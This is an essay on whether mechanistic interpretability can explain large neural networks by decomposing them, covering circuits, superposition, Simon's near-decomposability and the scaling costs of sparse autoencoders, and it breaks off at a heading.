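# Explaining large neural networks by taking them apart: limits of scale and the alternatives

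## What it means to explain a network by its parts

A decompositional method explains a neural network by dividing it into parts, finding out what each part does, and showing how the parts together cause the network's behaviour. Most of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. It is needed because developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers have convincingly explained some small pieces of networks this way, but whether the approach can explain a whole large network is disputed. Other methods try to explain networks without first dividing them into parts.

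### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one quantity in the calculation affects another. Training changes the parameters little by little to improve the outputs, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The intermediate numbers that the network computes while processing an input are its activations, which differ from one input to the next.

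Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and neurons, which work on one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The layer adds all these outputs to the vector it received. If x is the vector at some position, then in outline

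x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + outputs of the attention heads + output of the neurons.

This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, the output of an early head remains available to every later layer unless something cancels it. Chris Olah describes the result in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) as implicit weights that link components across layers. A component in a transformer can therefore interact with many others, in nearby or distant layers. In a small example from *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a language model given "ABABA" can predict "B" using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier "A" and work with other heads that attend to the token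 after it.

Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. The parameters correspond to the binary file, the activations to the program's state while it runs, and the architecture to the processor. The source code is missing because nobody wrote any. Decompositional research is an attempt to recover something like it.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A unit is whatever a decomposition treats as one part. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but the feature a researcher wants to find may not correspond to a single neuron. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest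 example.

In the same article, a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. If the features are single neurons in adjacent layers, the strength of a connection is the weight between them. If they are directions n₁ and n₂, the strength is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the two layers. Later work uses "circuit" more loosely, for any subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour.

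The definition of a feature remains unsettled. In 2023 Olah said he had no compelling definition. He thought of a feature as a fundamental unit of the network's computation, and did not want the definition to depend on human understanding. Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found satisfactory formal definitions elusive.

Neurons make poor units partly because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that this makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider one by one.

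One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This causes little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Many features can also fit with only slight overlap, because a space of n dimensions has exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, though only n that are exactly so.

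According to Olah, transformers show much more superposition than vision models. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations may span several layers. Much recent work therefore replaces neurons with learned features. These often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary.

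### The steps of an explanation

A decompositional explanation has four steps. The researcher chooses the units, traces how they affect one another, describes what each does, and checks the description against the network. Sharkey and colleagues count only three, because they include tracing in description. But tracing and description can fail separately. A researcher can know that one unit affects another without knowing what either represents. When a check fails, the fault may lie in the description or in the choice of units, so the researcher may have to start over.

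Researchers usually check an explanation by intervening on the network. In ablation, they switch a unit off, or replace its value with a neutral one, and record what changes. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of 2020 slides on convolutional (image-processing) networks, Olah describes removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks from InceptionV1. The network then misclassified animals that faced right. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of a network into another. Suppose a model completes one sentence with "Paris" and a similar one with "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that activation carries information that affects the answer. A correlation between the activation and the topic would not be enough to show this.

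Philosophers of biology and neuroscience worked out an account of these steps decades ago, and Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies it to neural networks. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they lead from set-up conditions to termination conditions. In an image classifier, the set-up conditions include the learned parameters and the input image, and the termination condition is a probability for each category.

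William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists find such mechanisms. Decomposition breaks the system's overall behaviour into simpler functions, or its structure into components. Localization assigns each function to a component. Scientists may then attempt recomposition, building a working model from what they have learned about the parts to see whether it reproduces the phenomenon. They stop decomposing when they reach components that their field regards as unproblematic. In a neural network, such components are easy to find, because basic operations such as multiplication need no further explanation.

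Localization is the risky step, because it assumes that a function is carried out in a particular place. Herbert Simon's near-decomposable systems, discussed in the next section, come close to meeting this assumption. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has doubted that a map of subcomponents would suffice for deep networks, whose functional units are, in her words, "tiny, simple, and numerous". Rabiza replies that researchers have since found units larger than the neuron, such as circuits and patterns of activation. This is a good answer wherever such units are found, but it does not show that they exist throughout a network.

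### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best-known success of the approach concerns the simple ability to detect curves. InceptionV1 developed neurons that respond to curved lines while learning to sort photographs into categories, though nobody designed it to. The network is convolutional, so each neuron is a filter that slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position.

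Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten curve-detecting neurons in a layer named 3b. Each responds most to curves at a particular angle, and its response falls off gradually as the curve rotates. They first generated images that made the neurons respond as strongly as possible, and these images reliably showed curves. Many of the photographs that most excited one neuron showed clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks. Tracing the response back to the previous layer showed that the curves in the images were responsible. Drawings of plain curves provided further evidence, producing responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

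The results were less clear for weak responses. One author sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Strong responses went with curves, but the neuron fires weakly or not at all most of the time. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The article attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, which is plausible but not the only possible explanation. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the response by several standard deviations.

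Once the neurons had been described, researchers could interpret the weights between them. Olah and colleagues show the connection from an earlier curve detector to a later one as a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two prefer similar angles, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron responds to short curved pieces arranged along that curve. Detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it. The pattern of weights rotates with the neurons' preferred angle. Traced back to the input, the circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm is short. It combines simple edge detectors (Gabor filters) into detectors for rough lines, those into detectors for lines and early curves, and these into curve detectors. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) treats the circuit as a model case of mechanistic discovery.

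The last step was recomposition, in which *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the circuit from scratch. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without any training on images. When shown drawn curves of many radii and angles, these neurons responded much like the ones in the trained network.

Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that a false account of the circuit would probably have failed it. They are right about the core of the algorithm, since a wrong account of how lines make curves would be very unlikely to have produced working curve detectors. The test is weaker evidence that the account is complete, because it compared the two sets of neurons on curves, the stimuli the theory is about. Olah and colleagues also concede that the natural circuit contains many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

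Later work has added to the inventory more than it has corrected it. The ten neurons left some angles uncovered, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) notes that polysemantic neurons had limited early circuit work in the network's later layers. Using learned features as units, it traces a circuit in those layers that ends in detectors for fluffy white dogs and dog legs.

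InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, counting each filter once, so the ten curve detectors are about one in a thousand. The first five layers together have 1,056 neurons, according to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). In slides from the same year, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 "quite well", and added that no human being fully understood any non-trivial network. InceptionV1 was a small network even then, and language models now have billions of parameters. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged the field to be still a considerable distance from most of its goals.

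### Three senses of scaling

People may mean different things when they ask whether decomposition scales, and a method can scale well in one sense but badly in another.

In one sense, a method scales if it still works, with manageable effort, on a network with far more units. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on ten curve-detector neurons and spent months, but they say the basics were clear at first glance and the extra time went into studying them in depth. Software can display the images that most excite a neuron within seconds. A first sketch of each part therefore takes little time, though a thorough study takes much longer.

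Another is the complexity of the behaviour. Curves are easy to draw and vary, and a person can say in advance what a curve detector should do. The same tests already require a three-dimensional model for a dog's head, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a drawn curve would be for refusing a harmful request. Some behaviours of language models have a readable structure. Anthropic researchers studied how a model determines when to break a line of text (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). Some features represent the number of characters so far and others the width of the line. The model combines them into an estimate of the remaining space and uses it to determine whether the next word will fit. Line breaking is more complex than curve detection, but it still has a clear right answer, which many behaviours of interest lack.

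The remaining sense is completeness, or how much of the computation behind a behaviour the explanation captures. An explanation can be correct but incomplete, as with induction heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that a full account of the "ABABA" example would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting "B". Accumulating partial accounts may not produce a complete one. Olah and colleagues accept that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole model, but expect that with enough effort the larger claims could be broken down into smaller ones. The account of the curve circuit does not test that expectation because, although nearly complete, it covers a very simple behaviour involving very few parts.

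### Methods that leave the network whole

A non-decompositional method explains or predicts a network's behaviour without first dividing the network into parts with separate roles. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is a pure example because it does not examine the network's internals. It fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs to show which input features mattered for a given decision.

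Most methods are less pure. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a chosen concept from a network's activations. They have to pick a layer to read from, and a layer is a part, but probing involves no claim about how that layer divides further or what the pieces do. Representation engineering, which locates high-level concepts in a network's activations, is harder to classify. Its proponents offer it as an alternative to circuits, while the philosophers Kästner and Crook count it as mechanistic interpretability. They also use "holistic" for an explanation of a network's entire functional structure, which they expect researchers to reach by decomposition, so the word doesn't separate methods that take networks apart from those that don't.

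These methods differ in how much their results depend on the network's parts having separate roles. If the parts had no separate roles, a LIME explanation would not change and a probe could still predict well, but the account of the curve circuit would be false.

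## When a complex system can be taken apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon gave an influential account of how separate the roles of a system's parts must be before people can study the parts one at a time. He defined a complex system as a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer how the whole behaves, so Simon thought it consistent to be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice. Most of the dispute about neural networks is also practical. Nobody doubts that the weights and the input determine what a network computes, but people disagree about whether a description in terms of parts can be both short enough to understand and accurate enough to use.

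### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Many complex systems are hierarchies, made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on their aggregate behavior but hardly on the details of what happens inside them.

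Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

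The same idea can be written as a matrix of the rates at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. If the cubicles are grouped by room, all the large entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. How small ε must be depends on how much error is acceptable.

Very few conceivable systems have such a matrix, but Simon thought they were common in nature. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever the phone interrupts him, while the other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Evolution should likewise reach complex forms much faster through stable intermediate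 ones.

This argument does not carry over easily to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling finished parts, so it lacks the pressure that favours subassemblies in the story. Simon also raised the possibility that the world looks hierarchical partly because we fail to notice or understand the parts that are not. Similarly, the circuits that researchers have explained may be the ones that were easiest to isolate, which is a reason for caution when generalising from them.

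### A worked example

Take two rooms with two cubicles each, and call the temperatures A1 and A2 in one room and B1 and B2 in the other. The coupling is 1 within a pair and ε between each variable and both members of the other pair:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | ε | ε |
| **A2** | 1 | – | ε | ε |
| **B1** | ε | ε | – | 1 |
| **B2** | ε | ε | 1 | – |

Heat flows in proportion to the coupling and the difference in temperature, so

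rate of change of A1 = (A2 − A1) + ε(B1 − A1) + ε(B2 − A1).

Let the four temperatures start at 100, 60, 40 and 0. The averages of the pairs are then 80 and 20, and the overall average is 50. Someone who treats the pairs separately sets ε to zero and predicts A1 = 80 + 20e^(−2t) at time t. The exact solution is

A1 = 50 + 30e^(−4εt) + 20e^(−(2+2ε)t).

| Time | Prediction for A1, pairs separate | Exact A1, ε = 0.01 | Error | Exact A1, ε = 0.5 | Error |
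|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.71 | 81.48 | 1.23 | 55.06 | 27.65 |
| 5 | 80.00 | 74.56 | 5.44 | 50.00 | 30.00 |
| 25 | 80.00 | 61.04 | 18.96 | 50.00 | 30.00 |

With ε = 0.01, treating the pairs separately works well at first and then becomes less accurate. But by time 5 the two variables in each pair are almost identical, while the averages of the pairs are still about 49 apart. From then on, the two averages can replace the four variables. This simplification is possible because differences within a pair shrink about 50 times as fast as the difference between the pairs. With ε = 0.5 they shrink only one and a half times as fast. Treating the pairs separately is already badly wrong at time 1, and there is no long period when the variables within each pair are nearly equal but the pairs still differ.

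Each variable has one link of 1 to its partner and two links of 0.5 to the other pair, so its total coupling to the other pair is as strong as its coupling to its partner. A hundred links of 0.01 would have the same total. In a network with thousands of units, showing that each link between groups is weak is therefore not enough to show that the groups can be separated.

The comparison with neural networks is loose in other ways too. Heat in the building has time to settle, whereas a transformer stops after a fixed number of layers. The effect of one unit on another in a network can also depend on the input, unlike the constant couplings in the building. And every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared residual stream. Simon met a similar difficulty in economics, where he had to loosen his definition because household consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the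 economy.

### When the whole is more than the sum of its parts

People sometimes object to decomposition on the ground that a complex whole is more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, calls a property of a system aggregative if the whole is only the sum of the parts, which requires four conditions. The property must stay the same when parts change places. It must change only in amount when parts are added or removed. It must stay the same when the system is divided in different ways and put back together. The parts must not strengthen or weaken one another's contributions to it. Mass comes close to meeting all four conditions. A property that fails some of them is emergent, which for Wimsatt means that it depends on how the parts are organised.

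The number of parameters in a network is aggregative, but its ability to recognise a dog is emergent, because it depends on how the parts are organised. Decomposition can still explain emergent properties. A curve detector in InceptionV1, for example, works only because the line detectors that feed it have the right arrangement, and researchers explained it by describing that arrangement. Wimsatt regards emergence as compatible with reduction. It is a problem only for someone who expects a list of parts, without their organisation, to explain the whole.

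The biologist Richard Levins's distinction between aggregate, composed and evolved systems, which Wimsatt took up again in 2006, raises a more serious difficulty. An engineer can specify each part of a composed system completely by studying it in isolation. The parts of an evolved system have developed together and are "not even obviously separable" (Levins, quoted by Wimsatt). A trained network resembles an evolved system in this respect, because its weights all changed together during training.

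Wimsatt suggests that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions. He also warns that approximations can make a system look more aggregative than it is, just as a smooth curve looks straight near any one point. Researchers who estimate a unit's importance from very small changes to it run the same risk, because two units may have effects that simply add up when the changes are small but interfere with each other when the changes are large.

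### Systems with no separable parts

*Network representation and complex systems* (Rathkopf, 2015) describes the opposite extreme from Simon's building. In a non-decomposable system, the behaviour of any component depends, even over a short time, on the behaviour of many other individual components. A component can be a single element or any group of elements short of the whole. This means that no group is even nearly independent of the rest, and any description that summarises the groups will be inaccurate.

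Rathkopf's example is an epidemic, where the spread of a disease depends on exactly who meets whom. He thinks the overall pattern of connections can still explain such systems, an approach called topological explanation. Some philosophers of the life sciences are more pessimistic. According to Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* (2019), these "holists" argue that context-sensitivity and dynamic interaction undermine decomposition, and infer that mechanistic explanation fails too. That inference is premature if researchers have tried only one way of dividing the system.

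Taken strictly, Rathkopf's definition of non-decomposability does not fit an ordinary neural network. The attention heads in a transformer's first layer depend on the input tokens but not on any other head or neuron. InceptionV1 also contains at least one nearly independent group of units, since the hand-built curve circuit worked without the rest of the trained network. But a network that does not meet the definition is not necessarily nearly decomposable. Some of its behaviours may come from separable groups of units and others from thousands of units that each matter. I expect large language models to have both kinds of behaviour.

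### Too many parts to map

Even a network that does divide into parts may have too many of them, so Creel doubted that a map of its subcomponents would be enough. Her 2020 argument concerns structural transparency, her term for knowing how a program's code carries out its algorithm. Such a map helps with ordinary software because each subcomponent has a recognisable job. Rabiza reports that Creel grants that people may be able to follow some paths from input to output, but thinks that understanding every subcomponent can be prohibitively complex.

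Rabiza answers that researchers have found better units than neurons, but this addresses only half of the argument. In 2023 an Anthropic team divided a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 learned features. The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons, but there were about eight times as many of them, which can make a full explanation longer. Later work, such as the 2025 study of line breaking, has explained behaviours in more capable models, but still one at a time.

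In a 2023 manuscript that Rabiza discusses, the philosopher Daniel Kostić goes further and argues that the complexity of deep networks makes a complete mechanistic explanation impossible in practice from the start. Such an explanation would specify every relevant component, what it does and how it fits with the others.

Rabiza concedes that success with small models does not guarantee success with large ones. InceptionV1 has between five and six million parameters, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. He accepts that mechanistic analysis may reach only small, local subsystems, much as in neuroscience, and that knowing what each part does may not reveal the high-level rules that govern the whole. But he argues that an incomplete explanation, or "mechanism sketch", can still be informative, and that researchers can turn to topological explanation where decomposition fails.

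This is a reasonable reply to Kostić, since biologists learn a great deal from mechanisms they only partly understand. It is less reassuring for anyone who needs to rule out a particular behaviour, because the unexplained part could contain a mechanism that produces it.

### What safety requires

Developers cannot test a system on every possible input, and a method that explains single decisions does not show how the system will respond to new inputs. Kästner and Crook therefore argue that, to anticipate failures, people need to know how the system's components work together to produce its behaviour. They cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations.

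Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Sticking a label that reads "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain it. But researchers who studied the model's internals in 2021 found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be dangerous.

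The example shows that decomposition can explain an important failure. It gives less support to the larger claim that mechanistic methods can explain whole systems, because a few neurons were enough to explain the mistake and most of CLIP remained unexplained. If safety requires knowing a system's entire functional organisation, and researchers can learn only parts of it, Kästner and Crook's argument is a reason not to rely on such systems in dangerous settings. Even if safety requires knowing only some parts, researchers still have to work out which ones.

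### One decomposition or many

Disagreement about the right units would matter less if a network had no single correct set of them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers often assume a "One True Decomposition" without defending it. Their example is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder finds either fewer, broader features or a larger number of narrower ones, depending on its settings. Researchers have no principled way to choose between these results, and many see this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features.

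Williams and colleagues reply that other sciences work at several levels without treating one as the real one. Neuroscientists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity when explaining a brain circuit, and as a complicated process of ion channels opening and closing when explaining the cell. The best level depends on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. *Complexity, Networks, And Non-Uniqueness (2013)* similarly argues against assuming that a complex system has one privileged structure, because a network model could represent many types of entity and relation.

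Simon's framework supports the point about levels. In a chemical system, setting ε just below the strength of the bonds within molecules makes molecules the units, and other thresholds give other units. But these levels are nested, and their existence doesn't mean that every way of dividing a system is equally good. In the four-variable example, suppose we instead pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and treat the new pairs separately. With ε = 0.01, the error for A1 at time 1 rises from 1.23 to 17.93. With ε = 0.5, it falls slightly, from 27.65 to 25.98. The original pairs are clearly the right ones when the coupling between them is weak, but there is no particular reason to prefer them when it is strong. Whether a network has a best decomposition at a given level therefore depends on the network, and philosophical argument alone cannot settle it.

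Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, disagree with Williams and colleagues. They hold that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. This is a stricter test than matching outputs, since two different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

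But it does not solve the problem of feature splitting, because a coarse set of features and a fine one both pass if they reproduce the activations equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and the precision those goals require, so in practice the two positions are closer than they look.

### Whether people could understand the parts

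A network could divide neatly into parts that no human can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's behaviour but cannot be translated into human terms. These differ from merely unfamiliar concepts, which people could learn with effort and a good explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts pose no serious obstacle. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time and aids such as external memory; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The idea resembles the universality of computers, any of which can in principle simulate any other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they give no arguments for either form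 and do not define the class of intelligences.

The strong form is hard to test because its defenders can blame any failure on too little time or a poor explanation. The weak form could be tested if researchers agreed on how to measure "most", for instance by the share of variation in a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Circuits such as the curve detectors show that some learned mechanisms are understandable, which nobody denies. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that understandable explanations exist, and finding them could take more work than is feasible.

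### How to measure near-decomposability

To find out whether a trained network is nearly decomposable, researchers would first choose the units, then measure how strongly each affects the others. Weights alone are a poor guide, since a large weight has no effect when the unit behind it is inactive. Researchers could get a better measure by changing one unit at a time, over many inputs, and recording how much every other unit changes. The results would fill a matrix like the one for the building. An algorithm could then look for the grouping that leaves the least influence between groups.

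A simple summary is the share of all influence that crosses between groups. In the example with four variables, this share is 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is about 2% when ε is 0.01 and 50% when ε is 0.5. Because it adds up all the links, it would also detect a large number of weak ones. Researchers would need to compare it with the share in networks with randomly shuffled weights, since a grouping algorithm will find groups in almost anything.

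A low share would not be enough, because changing units one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several units change together. Simon's two propositions suggest a more direct test. Researchers could hold the rest of the network at typical values and check whether a group still behaves normally on new inputs. If it does not, they could replace the detailed outputs of the other groups with a few summary numbers and see whether normal behaviour returns. Repeating this on increasingly large networks would show whether they become harder to decompose.

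The reconstruction of the curve circuit is only a partial test of this kind, because it did not measure how much groups elsewhere in InceptionV1 influence each other.

The result of any such measurement also depends on which units the researchers choose. Because of superposition, a matrix of InceptionV1's neurons would show cars and dogs as entangled even if the network processes them separately. Low influence between groups would be good evidence that a particular decomposition works, but high influence could mean either that the network has no separable parts or that the researchers chose the wrong units.

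## Learned features as the parts

If neurons are the wrong units, the superposition hypothesis suggests a way to find better ones. As long as only a few of the overlapping features are active on any input, an algorithm could recover their directions from the activations without anyone listing the features in advance. Researchers have used one popular algorithm, the sparse autoencoder, to extract millions of features from large language models. Many of these features are easy to interpret, but researchers disagree about whether they are the network's own units or one convenient description among many.

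### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in a network, turns it into a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds x from that list. The first half is the encoder. For each entry i in its dictionary, it computes an activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ is a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list of all these activations is the sparse code. The decoder gives each entry a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to their activations:

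x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where c is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to minimise the average, over a huge number of activations, of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …).

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ makes the code sparser but increases the error. The penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by combining tiny activations with very long directions. No term in the loss depends on what the entries mean, so researchers interpret them afterwards, mostly by reading the texts that activate them.

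Suppose an activation has only two numbers, but the network uses it to store three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same three vectors, with bᵢ and c at zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder's three products are 2, −1.2 and −1.2, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2, all from the penalty.

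If the first two features are both present at strength 1, then x = (0.4, 0.8) and the products are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.88. The encoder picks the right two entries but gives each a strength of 0.4 instead of 1. The reconstruction is (0.16, 0.32), with a squared error of 0.288. The method therefore depends on overlapping features rarely occurring together.

The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage that happens in a dictionary of any size. When x = (2, 0), lowering the first activation from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training favours the lower value. Newer designs avoid shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted the TopK design, in which the encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is necessary. BatchTopK applies the limit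 to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold, and penalises the number of active entries instead of their strength.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic divided the 512 neurons of a small, single-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. One of the neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To find the features, the team trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion activations from the layer. One of the researchers then scored neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which were which. Anything scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable, and the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

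The team measured how much of the layer's contribution the features captured by replacing its activations with the reconstructions and testing how much worse the model predicted text. This did 21% as much damage as setting the activations to zero would have done, so the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features with a weaker penalty recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise more coarsely.

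Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the network. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. Another was active on code that adds numbers. When the researchers forced this feature on while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3.

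Explained variance measures how closely reconstructed activations match the originals numerically, which does not directly indicate how much of the model's capability they preserve. A small error may matter a lot if later layers rely on the direction it lies in, while a large one may be harmless. Gao and colleagues therefore measured capability directly when they trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation.

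On the measure that Bricken and colleagues used, the same dictionary recovered 98.2%. That figure is flattering because the measure compares the reconstruction with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 79% for the small model is not comparable because it concerns a layer of neurons whose removal does less damage. The loss from reconstructing a single layer of GPT-4 was large relative to the model's training compute.

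### Rare features and the cost of finding them

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The missing concepts were mostly rare. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries in the dictionary. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion working entries to have an even chance.

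Training such dictionaries would take a great deal of computing power, which grows with the number of entries multiplied by the amount of data. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the data must grow in proportion to the entries, in which case doubling the dictionary quadruples the computing power needed. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million working entries, so at that rate a billion would take roughly 7,000 times as much. They expected that finding every feature in every layer of Sonnet would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The computing power needed therefore grows with both the size of the network and the range of concepts it represents.

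Dead entries used to waste compute. About 65% of the entries in Sonnet's largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The problem got worse as dictionaries grew, but Gao and colleagues largely solved it by changing the training. They initialized the encoder better and added a loss term that put dead entries to use, which reduced their share to 7%.

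A dictionary can capture a concept without having a single feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone who searches the dictionary for a dangerous and rarely mentioned topic could still find no feature for it.

Adding more entries would not completely solve the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Some features were far more common than others, as in real text. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries and the correct average number of active features, 20. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but only TopK recovered as many as 43% of the true features. The other three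 recovered 7–9%, nearly all from among the most common.

In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. Since the features were recoverable, BatchTopK failed because of its training, not because it had too few entries. But 20 active features in 100 dimensions is unusually crowded. The same team's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, used 80 to 320 active entries in 2,304 dimensions. The 7–9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many features autoencoders find in real models, though it does show that an autoencoder can have high explained variance and still miss most of the features.

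### Splitting, merging and absorption

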